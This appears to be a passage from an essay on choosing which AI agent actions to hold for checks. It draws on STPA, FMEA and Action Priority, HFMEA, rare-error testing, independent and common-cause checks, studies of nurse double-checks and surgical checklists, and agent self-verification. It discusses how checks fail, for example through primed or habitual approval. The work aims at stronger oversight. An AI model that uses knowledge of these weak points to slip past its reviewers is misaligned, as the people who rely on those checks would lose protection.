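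Muschara's critical step mapping works at a finer scale. Engineers and operators go through a written procedure line by line and mark every action that transfers energy, moves matter or transmits information. For each one, they ask whether losing control would do immediate, irreversible and intolerable harm. He compares this to failure modes and effects analysis, which scores the ways a component can fail, but his method is used to find consequences rather than errors. An agent often has no written procedure because it plans as it goes, but a team can go through its list of tools instead.

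System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) goes further by including accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, which Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* can happen even when no component has failed. Suppose a nurse corrects the child's weight while the dosing program is working from a copy it made a minute earlier, as its designers intended. The child gets the wrong dose, but a search for faulty parts would find none, because the record is right, the program calculates correctly and the pump delivers the dose the program sets.

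Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure (which people and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback comes back), identify the unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to them. An unsafe control action takes one of four forms. For the command that starts the infusion pump, they would be:

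- Not given: the system never starts the pump, and the patient goes without the drug.
- Wrongly given: the system starts the pump with another patient's syringe attached.
- Mistimed: the system starts the pump too early, too late or out of order, for instance before an earlier drug has cleared.
- Wrongly prolonged or cut short: the pump runs on after the full dose, or stops halfway.

Analysts go through these four forms for every command in the diagram, without asking whether each case is likely. Guidance from the Japanese embedded-systems association JASA (2025) gives the example of a brake command during a normal take-off. An analyst may doubt that this could ever happen, but should list it and leave the question to the scenario step. If the case proves plainly impossible, the analyst can drop it and note the reason.

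*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis. Without an accident to start from, it identifies hazards such as an unlogged call to the language model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The step before the report is emailed is an obvious place for a checkpoint, but anyone who thought the tool only wrote documents could easily have missed it.

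The evidence here that STPA finds more than older methods is encouraging but thin. Lecture slides by Kim describe its use on the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. In three months, two people found so many flaws that the developers postponed deployment by six months to fix them. The slides also report that Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything its fault tree analysis had, plus additional scenarios. These are second-hand summaries of successes, and they don't prove that any of the additional scenarios would have happened.

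STPA also depends on the diagram, because analysts cannot examine a command they did not know the system could give. An agent with command-line access can give almost any command. Waghmare and Sufi address this by putting every unrecognized tool call in the irreversible class until somebody has examined it. This is safe, but it holds up many harmless actions, and a team that wants fewer interruptions has to classify them.

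### Actions that never happen

Action checks cannot catch the first form of unsafe control action, in which the system fails to act when it should. If the system never proposes to start the pump, or never sends the command to stop it in time, a checkpoint has nothing to hold. Likewise, if a clinical assistant fails to suggest an urgent test, its reviewer has nothing to reject. Adding checkpoints or improving the checks would not help in any of these cases.

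A later checkpoint can reveal some omissions. If the site had required a check before the last nut came off the steam valve, the checker could have asked whether anyone had vented the line. Similarly, anyone who had to approve the start of digging could have asked for the missing excavation permit. A designer can therefore catch an omitted preparation by listing it among the conditions for the critical step that depends on it.

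Where no later action depends on the missing one, the designer needs a monitor set up with what should happen and by when, such as an alarm that sounds if the pump has not started by 3 p.m. or is still running at 4 p.m. The "not given" entries in an STPA table are a good source of these deadlines. They also apply to the checks themselves, because a check that blocks a correct action (a false stop) causes an omission. A patient who needs the drug is no better off when a reviewer withholds it than when the system fails to give it. Before placing a checkpoint in front of E, the hospital would have to work out what happens to the patient while the pump waits.

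## Error frequency and error severity

Tracing consequences shows how bad a wrong action can get, but not how often a system will take it. In the hospital example, it would be a mistake for designers to start with the most common errors in their log, though they may want to because those errors make up most of it.

The figures below are invented. Each action has an error rate, the share of times the system gets it wrong, and a severity, the average harm per error. A miscounted delivery causes roughly one unit of harm. Multiplying the error rate by the severity gives the expected harm each time the system takes the action.

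| Action | Error rate | Severity (units per error) | Expected harm (units per action) | Share of all errors | Share of all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: record a delivery | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 1% |
| B: order drugs | 2% | 5 | 0.1 | 22% | 2% |
| C: record a weight | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 11% | 2% |
| D: fill a syringe | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 11% | 9% |
| E: start the pump | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 1% | 87% |

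If the system takes each action equally often, E accounts for about 1 per cent of the errors and 87 per cent of the expected harm. A accounts for more than half of the errors and about 1 per cent of the expected harm.

Each severity is an average over everything that can follow an error. C has a severity of only 10, although a wrong weight can kill, because most wrong weights are close to correct or are caught by the dose limit or an alert nurse. The example also assigns harm to the action where the error began, so an overdose from a wrong weight is assigned to C even though the pump delivers it. A check just before E that also tested the recorded weight and the contents of the syringe could therefore prevent harm from C, D and E, which account for 97 per cent of the total.

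### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers had to rank failures long before software agents existed, and their usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), FMEA dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s. A team lists the ways each part or process step can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A detection score of 10 means that the existing controls would probably miss the failure.

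An analysis can have hundreds of lines, so the team needs an order in which to work through them. For decades it got one by multiplying the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams deal with the highest numbers first. Some customers also require suppliers to act on any number above a threshold, often 100, although Barsalou notes that guidance on the method advises against thresholds.

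Suppose one failure could kill somebody (scored 10) but is rare (2), and the existing controls usually catch it (2). Its scores multiply to 40. Another failure is a minor annoyance (3), but it is common (7) and the controls often miss it (6). Its scores multiply to 126. A supplier working to a threshold of 100 would fix the minor failure but not the potentially lethal one.

The scores can't settle whether a rare, well-controlled failure deserves a low place, as a defender of the method could argue. They are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. An occurrence score of 2 might stand for one failure in 10,000 or one in a million. If the lethal failure does 5,000 units of harm and gets past the controls one time in ten, its expected harm is 0.05 at the first rate and 0.0005 at the second. If the annoyance does 1 unit of harm, happens once in 100 times and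 gets past the controls half the time, its expected harm is 0.005. The lethal failure's expected harm is therefore either ten times the annoyance's or a tenth of it, but the risk priority numbers are 40 for the lethal failure and 126 for the annoyance in both cases.

Relabelling the severity ranks exposes the same problem. It can change how the products rank the failures, and a ranking that depends on the labels can't be measuring risk. If the team called its top severity rank 100 instead of 10 and left the other ranks alone, every failure would keep its place on the severity scale, but the product for the lethal failure would rise from 40 to 400 and overtake the product for the annoyance.

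*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* lists further defects, including gaps in the scale and very different failures that receive the same number. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000. Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures that both come to 240, one scoring 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the other scoring 3, 8 and 10. Inspectors would catch nearly every case of the first, but any they missed could kill the customer, while the second could at most annoy the customer.

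Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, also reject multiplying ranks and propose ranking failures by expected cost instead. The hospital table uses expected harm in the same way. Multiplication is valid there because an error rate of 2 per cent is twice a rate of 1 per cent, and 10 units of harm are meant to be twice as bad as 5. However, somebody has to commit to actual numbers, which is harder than choosing a rank.

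### What replaced the risk priority number

In June 2019, the American car industry's standards group, AIAG, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA (AIAG, 2019). Until then, suppliers to both countries' manufacturers often had to prepare separate analyses. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), one of the main changes is that a rating called Action Priority replaces the risk priority number. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another automotive standard, also introduces Action Priority, but Barsalou reports that it lets companies use either Action Priority or the risk priority number.

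Teams still give the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. As Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains, the table covers all 1,000 combinations and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The answer is High, Medium or Low. For High, the team has to act or document why the present controls are good enough. For Medium it should do one or the other, and for Low it need do nothing. Barsalou condenses the table into a matrix, which contains these ratings for failures with a severity of 9 or 10:

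| Occurrence score | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Action Priority separates the Quality Digest pair, rating the potentially lethal failure High and the annoyance Medium. In the other pair, it rates both the lethal failure, with scores of 10, 2 and 2, and the annoyance, with 3, 7 and 6, as Low. The annoyance no longer ranks higher, but the team still doesn't have to act on the failure that could kill. In this respect, Action Priority is weaker than the older practice, which, according to Quality Digest, required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

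The bottom row matters most for autonomous systems. Even a catastrophic failure that nobody could detect is rated Low if the team gives it an occurrence score of 1. That is reasonable for a mechanical part that physically cannot fail that way, but for a new software agent, a score of 1 would often mean only that nobody has seen the failure yet.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores to compare the workloads from the two methods. Of these, 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, the threshold for action, while 3,199 had a High Action Priority. However, 249 of the High combinations fell below the threshold, and 625 of the Low ones reached it. Real scores aren't spread evenly over the scale, so the proportions would differ in an actual analysis.

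The US Department of Veterans Affairs went further in adapting the method for its hospitals. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) explains that it did so because hospital staff who applied the standard severity scale scored nearly everything 10, since almost any failure in a care process can injure a patient. The department's version, HFMEA, has four categories of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and four of probability, from remote (once in 5 to 30 years) to frequent (several times a year). A matrix gives each pair a hazard score from 1 to 16.

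The scores in the matrix are themselves products of ranks from 1 to 4, so HFMEA inherits part of the old flaw. A catastrophic but remote failure scores 4, the same as a minor but frequent one, and both fall below the cut-off of 8. What rescues the catastrophic failure is a decision tree that the team works through after scoring:

1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, go to question 3.
2. If not, is this step a single-point weakness, meaning that its failure alone would bring down the system or harm somebody? If it isn't, stop.
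3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that people will discover it before it does any damage? If so, stop. Otherwise, act.

DeRosier and colleagues illustrate the decision tree with a fictitious review of a blood test for prostate cancer. An order that never reaches the laboratory scores only 4, but the failure stays in the review as a single-point weakness because the laboratory cannot run a test it doesn't know about. One possible cause, a busy fax line, needs no further analysis because staff would notice it.

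HFMEA rates failures by how often they occur over time, so the same action can fall into different categories at different sites. Suppose a large hospital starts the pump 20 times a day. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it can expect about seven wrong starts a year, which makes the failure frequent and gives it the maximum score of 16. At the same error rate, a small clinic that starts the pump once a week can expect one wrong start in 19 years. The failure scores 4 there, and the hazard stays in the analysis only because of the second question.

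The third question is the weak point because the team has to judge whether a control is effective. In an example about gas cylinders, DeRosier and colleagues count connectors that physically fit only the right gas as an effective control, and that is hard to dispute. But a team could also decide that a nurse who usually spots mistakes is effective enough, which would remove the lethal hazard from the list. The article was written at the start of the programme and has no data on whether HFMEA prevented harm.

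### The argument for ranking by severity

Action Priority and HFMEA both move severity towards the front, and the critical-step method from industrial safety considers almost nothing else. The reasoning behind this can be set out in steps:

1. Checks cost time and money, so a designer has to choose which actions to hold.
2. The value of a check is the harm it prevents, which is the error rate times the severity times the share of wrong actions that the check stops.
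3. Severity varies much more from action to action than error rates do.
4. Before a system is in use, people can estimate severity by tracing consequences, but they cannot measure the rate of a rare error.
5. Designers should therefore rank actions by severity first, and use error rates to choose among actions of similar severity.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which is an empirical claim. In the hospital example, error rates differ by a factor of 50 and severities by a factor of 5,000. Severity probably also varies more than error rate for many agents, because one language model chooses all the actions, which range from trivial to lethal. This is less plausible for a system that combines a model's judgements with mechanical interlocks, where one action may go wrong once in ten times and another once in ten million.

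Ranking actions by the worst imaginable outcome of an error fails because anyone with enough imagination can connect a miscounted delivery to a death. The Veterans Affairs staff ran into this problem in practice, since a scale on which everything scores 10 gives no ranking. Critics can therefore object that a designer who considers severity alone would have to check every conceivable disaster. The objection is much weaker when severity is averaged over what actually follows an error, because the average accounts for the barriers between a wrong count and a death. C and E could both cause a death, but their average severities are far apart.

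A second objection is that frequent small harms add up. The table gives expected harm per action, but the system may record many deliveries for every pump it starts. At 100 deliveries per start, A does as much harm in total as E (100 × 0.05 = 5), and beyond that it does more. That doesn't mean every delivery record should wait for a check, because a reviewer would have to examine 100 records to prevent as much harm as by examining one pump command. Staff can usually correct a stock count afterwards, so the hospital would do better to find out why the system miscounts, or to reconcile the stock every evening. The hospital should therefore use harm per action to decide which actions wait for a check, though total harm helps show which processes need repair.

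The third objection, that severity estimates are guesses, is harder to answer. Nobody can observe that a wrong pump start does 5,000 times the harm of a wrong stock count. Somebody has to put a death, a delay and a returned order on one scale, and people will disagree about how. The best response is to test how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. E would tie with D for first place if its true severity were 500, a tenth of the estimate, and with B and C if it were 100, a fiftieth. The case for checking E therefore holds even if the estimate is far too high. Any small revision could reverse the order of B and C, so there is little point in arguing about it.

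Guesses about error rates have the same effect on expected harm as guesses about severity. The fourth premise is a reason to trust guesses about error rates even less, at least for rare errors.

### Do small errors predict grave ones?

Some safety managers believe that reducing minor errors also reduces severe ones. If they are right, a developer doesn't have to choose between reducing frequent errors and reducing severe ones, because working on the most common mistakes should also make the worst ones rarer.

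The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing no injury. Later authors drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Hardly anyone disputes that minor accidents outnumber major ones, but the triangle is also used to claim that reducing minor accidents reduces major ones in proportion, which requires both to have the same causes.

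The second claim fails when minor and severe harms have different causes. At a factory, for example, most injuries might be minor cuts and twisted ankles, while the risk of death comes from a high-voltage cable. Better gloves and tidier floors could prevent most of the injuries but barely change the risk of death.

Small injuries could still be a warning sign, because managers who neglect minor hazards may also neglect those that could kill someone. But the small injuries do not create the risk of a death, so preventing them with gloves would not reduce the danger from the cable.

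Near misses are a better guide where they arise in the same way as accidents. In the driving data that Dunn and colleagues coded, unsafe behaviour, eyes off the road and an unexpected traffic event occurred together in about a quarter of both the crashes and the near-crashes. That similarity is a reason to study near-crashes, but it doesn't prove that preventing them would reduce crashes proportionally.

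Minor errors are therefore informative about grave ones only if they share a mechanism. In the hospital, a weight that is off by a harmless 2 per cent because somebody rounded it is little evidence of overdose risk. A weight entered in pounds would have led to an overdose if a nurse had not caught it, so the hospital should treat that error almost as seriously as an injury. Miscounted deliveries do not share a mechanism with wrong pump starts. Halving A's error rate would reduce the system's total errors by 27 per cent but expected harm by only 0.4 per cent.

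A shared language model complicates this somewhat. If the system miscounts boxes because the model misreads numbers in general, the same weakness could cause it to misread an infusion rate. Developers can look for shared weaknesses by sorting errors by cause as well as by action, and by checking whether a fix for one action also improves the others. Without that evidence, they have no grounds to assume that improvements in one action carry over to another.

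### Why testing misses rare errors

If minor errors are an unreliable guide to severe ones, testers can measure the severe ones directly. But when severe errors are rare, this takes far more trials than most test programmes run.

Suppose a system takes an action n times in testing without an error. The developers want to know how high the true error rate p could be. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

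(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n. After 100 clean trials the rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3 per cent. Developers need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one error in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

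In the example, E goes wrong once in 1,000 times. Developers who tested 500 pump starts would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and might well conclude that the action was safe. Even a system that goes wrong only once in 10,000 times has a 26 per cent chance of at least one error in 3,000 trials.

The target for E is also stricter than 1 in 1,000, because its error rate would have to be 1 in 50,000 to reduce its expected harm to 0.1 units, the same as B and C. Demonstrating that rate takes about 150,000 trials without an error, and a hospital that starts the pump 20 times a day would need more than 20 years to collect them. The developers would almost certainly change the system in that time, and results from the old version would not fully count as evidence for the new one.

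The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running ten patient cases 300 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the system's errors depend mainly on the case, the effective number is much closer to ten. Test cases written by the developers may also leave out the circumstances that cause the error, such as two syringes with similar labels.

Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but they are useful only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failure. Testers can also search deliberately for hard cases. This usually finds flaws faster, but it doesn't give an error rate unless the testers know how often such cases occur in real use. If ten in a hundred deliberately confusing requests lead to a wrong pump start, the rate on the ward might be anything from negligible to alarming. Neither approach removes the need to decide about E before anyone has measured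 its error rate, so the decision has to rest mainly on severity.

### What an average accuracy hides

Developers commonly report a benchmark result as one figure, the percentage of tasks or actions the system got right. If a benchmark tested the five hospital actions equally often, the system would score 98.2 per cent on average.

Suppose the developers release a new version that makes half as many errors on A, at 2.5 per cent, but three times as many on E, at 0.3 per cent. The other rates stay the same. Expected harm over the five actions nearly triples, from 5.75 units to about 15.7, even though average accuracy rises to 98.6 per cent.

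The benchmark would probably be too small to reveal this, even if the developers broke the results down by action. With 1,000 test items, 200 of them pump starts, the old version has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect score on E and the new one a 55 per cent chance, so it would not be surprising if both scored perfectly. The improvement on A, from about ten errors in 200 items to about five, would be easier to notice.

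An average also depends on the mix of tasks. If the benchmark contained mostly delivery records, the score would barely reflect performance on the pump, and developers could raise it by adding easy items. Many benchmarks contain no severe actions. In nearly all the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, for example, no action touched any outside system, so an error rate from such runs covers only mistakes whose worst result is a wrong answer.

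A hospital choosing a system would learn more from a separate line for each class of action, giving the number of trials, the number of errors and the upper bound on the error rate. For E, that line might read "200 trials, no errors, true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent". At a severity of 5,000 units, the expected harm could then be as high as 75 units per start, 15 times the figure in the table.

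## What makes a check independent, and how many errors it catches

A check can prevent at most the expected harm of an action, and how much of that harm it prevents depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong actions it stops. In the hospital example, a check with a catch rate of 90 per cent would reduce the expected harm of a pump start from 5 units to 0.5, while one with a catch rate of 30 per cent would reduce it only to 3.5. A check tends to catch fewer errors the more it has in common with the system it checks.

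### Five dimensions of independence

A check adds little if all its information comes from the system that proposed the action, so a check on the child's dose has to include weighing the child again.

A checker that reasons like the system can make the same mistakes, even with fresh facts. For example, two copies of one language model may both misread a decimal point on a scanned prescription. A fixed dose limit in a drug pump's software would not make that mistake, but it would allow any wrong dose below the limit.

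Incentives can undermine even a checker who has good information and sound judgement. If a hospital assesses its pharmacists by how many orders they clear in an hour, each refusal hurts their assessment, while an approval has no bad consequences for them unless a patient comes to harm. A company that sells both a system and the software that checks it has a similar conflict of interest.

A check has to come after the relevant facts have settled but while somebody can still stop the action. The order of work within the check also matters. A nurse who sees the system's dose before calculating one to compare it with may just look for reasons why it is right.

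A checker who finds an error also needs the authority to refuse approval. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. If they keep quiet about an error, the drug still reaches the patient, however good their information and reasoning. In software, authority means that the action cannot take effect without the check's approval. If an agent can also reach a drug pump through an unchecked interface, it can act even when the check refuses.

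A check can be independent in one respect but not another. A second nurse usually has the authority to object and no stake in the first nurse's answer. But in what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse announces the dose while asking for the check, so the second no longer works from separate information.

### What a shared fault does to the arithmetic

Suppose a system gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, and a check missed 10 per cent of the errors in its developers' tests. If the check's misses are unrelated to the system's errors, it will also miss 10 per cent of those errors, so 0.1 per cent of all actions (1% × 10%) will be wrong and get through.

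But the 10 per cent comes from the developers' test errors, and the system's own errors may be different. If one fault causes both the system's mistakes and the check's misses, such as a wrong weight that both read from the record, the check may miss every mistake. This is called a common-cause failure, and it could let the full 1 per cent through, ten times what the designer expected.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let e be the system's error rate, m the share of unrelated errors that the check misses, and c the share of the system's errors that come from a fault it has in common with the check. If the check misses all of the shared errors, the rate of wrong actions that get through is

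e × [c + (1 − c) × m].

The table uses the same figures as before and adds a second check that is as good as the first and has the same shared fault.

| Share of errors with a shared cause (c) | Wrong actions that pass one check | Wrong actions that pass two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

If the errors have no shared cause, the second check cuts the remaining errors to a tenth. If even a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, the second check removes less than half of those remaining, because the shared errors pass every check of this kind. Replacing one of the checks with a different kind would then catch more errors than adding a third of the same kind.

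The shared cause can be the difficulty of the case itself, rather than a shared component or file. Two drugs with nearly identical names can confuse both a language model and a tired nurse, so the nurse's catch rate on ordinary errors will overstate the catch rate on this system's errors. To estimate c, developers need a sample of the system's own mistakes, because errors they invent for the test may leave out the ones that both the system and the checker find difficult.

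### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used two-person checks on medicines for decades, but good evidence that they work is scarce. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies: ten observational studies, two randomized trials in hospitals and one in a simulated setting. They rated only three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

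The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when they checked alone and 2.12 when they checked in pairs, so the second nurse prevented roughly 29 per cent of the errors. However, error rates fell on all the wards during the trial, possibly because the staff knew they were being studied, and some types of error were detected only if somebody reported them.

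The simulated trial measured catch rates more directly, because the researchers planted the errors. They gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient, one wrong dose and one wrong drug. Under the double-check procedure, 33 per cent caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9 and 54 per cent under single checks. The nurses who double-checked were giving insulin and the others a sedative, so the drugs may account for part of the difference. Within the double-check group, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones, but the group was too small for this to be strong evidence.

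The gap between the two errors may arise because a wrong drug can be plain from the label, while the checker has to do a calculation to find a wrong dose. That calculation is also the step nurses are most likely to skip. In a British children's hospital included in the review, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

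In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded whether each check was independent, primed, incomplete or missing. A reviewer who did not know the type of check then compared what the nurses had given with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5 per cent of these and an independent check for 1.0 per cent (36 doses).

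Where the policy required a double check, checking had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is consistent with anything from a useful reduction in the odds of an error to a modest increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study is evidence against primed checking, which is probably how most hospitals would carry out double checks. It provides little evidence about independent checks, because 36 doses are far too few to estimate their value.

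For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, and they did so for about a quarter of them. The double-checked doses in this group had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71), and the errors were less serious. People may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful anyway.

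In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with Koyama and colleagues that high-quality studies are lacking, but defended judicious use of independent double checks. The institute ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven strategies for reducing errors, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

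*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is weak evidence against the advice to check selectively. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But the analysis did not adjust for other differences between units, and units that report more errors may just be better at noticing them. Units that did no double-checking were also not significantly worse than those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks themselves made the difference.

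### Surgical checklists

A checklist makes a team stop and confirm facts before it continues. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team is largely checking its own work, so the checklist is more a structured pause than an independent check, although a nurse or anaesthetist may know something the surgeon does not.

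*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Hospitals around the world then adopted checklists, and in 2010 Ontario, Canada, began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

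*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the earlier eight-hospital study. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion, Ontario would have had about 400 in the later period, but the adjusted rate implies about 690.

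Several differences could explain the conflict. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvements made at the same time would have made the checklist look more effective. Their hospitals also had more room to improve. At the sites in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and most of the Ontario procedures were day surgery. Lack of training is a less convincing explanation, because 97 of the Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or another special intervention to introduce the checklist.

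The two studies also measured compliance differently. Haynes and colleagues counted how often teams took six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. In Ontario, almost every large community hospital later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, but that figure shows only that somebody recorded a completed list. Ontario is the better guide for anyone planning to make a check compulsory, because its hospitals introduced checklists under pressure from a public authority and not as volunteers in a trial.

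### Automation bias and habitual approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence against it. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The bias is a risk whenever a person is asked to approve a machine's proposal, because the proposal itself primes the reviewer.

Habit weakens review further, even among reviewers who don't especially trust machines. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 20 pump starts a day, a nurse who reviews every start will see a wrong one about once in 50 days. Approving every start unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. It would also save time on every shift, while the consequences would be rare and might fall on a colleague's shift.

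Medication checks between people show the same pattern. According to *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, the required second signature was "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That inference is usually sound, but it fails when the patient's weight or kidney function has changed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, time pressure and having no second nurse available among the reasons people skip checks, so telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

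Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, sometimes dozens of times in a session. The share of requests that users approve does not measure how well they check them. If 3 per cent of an agent's requests are wrong, a user who approves 97 per cent may have caught every error, or may have refused requests at random and caught almost none.

A more useful measure is the share of wrong requests that reviewers refuse. An organization can estimate it by planting known errors among real requests, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, as the researchers did with the 43 pairs of nurses. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of errors. Planted errors also keep reviewers in practice, but errors that are too easy to spot will make a careless reviewer look good.

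### Fixed rules applied before execution

A program that applies fixed rules is unaffected by fatigue or deference. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a program on shell commands, the typed instructions agents use to control a computer. It checks whether the command is grammatical, whether the tool it calls exists on the machine, and whether that tool accepts the options given, according to a list extracted from its help pages. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

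The test set contained 1,986 valid commands and four times as many invalid ones, made by damaging valid commands in known ways. The check stopped 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. All 198 false stops came from the options test, typically because a help page was incomplete or hard to parse. The other two tests caught half of the errors with no false stops.

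Letting the program abstain on one ambiguous type of option reduced false stops to 7.0 per cent without lowering the catch rate. However, none of the damaged commands contained an error of that type, so abstaining could not have lowered the catch rate in this test. Real agents may well make such errors.

The share of stops that are justified also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Four in five of the test commands were wrong, so nearly all the stops were justified. If an agent got only 2 per cent of its commands wrong, then out of 1,000 commands the check would stop 19 of the 20 wrong ones, along with 98 correct ones (or 69 if it abstains). A user who found that five out of six stops were mistaken might soon start overriding them. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of the two tests that produced no false stops, and giving a warning when only the options look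 suspicious.

The same study shows that the form of an action affects whether a check can work at all. An agent editing a file can specify the text to replace by line number or by quoting it. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of them. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, because the program rejected any quotation without a unique match. A stricter procedure with a minimum length of quoted text made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only about half of the edits to altered files, compared with 98 per cent for a more permissive method. The hospital could apply the same principle by requiring the pump command to include the patient's name and the drug, not just a bed number, so that the pump's software can compare them with the wristband and the syringe.

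Fixed rules of this kind cannot show whether an action is a good idea, so a correctly written command to delete the patient database would pass all three tests. The figures also come from artificial errors. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real language model, all of them valid, so nobody yet knows what share of agents' real mistakes the method would catch.

### Agents that check their own work

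A system that reviews its own work uses the same reasoning and mostly the same information as before, but it can still learn something by running a test. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how much this helps by running ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They used language models to find where in the logs each agent first had a complete solution, and to classify what its later checks concluded. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and graded it with the benchmark's official tests.

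The agents checked their work in 99.5 per cent of runs but found only 61 per cent of the wrong solutions, with the weakest agent finding 49 per cent and the strongest 72 per cent. When they reported an error, they were right 93 per cent of the time. They repaired 49 per cent of the errors they found.

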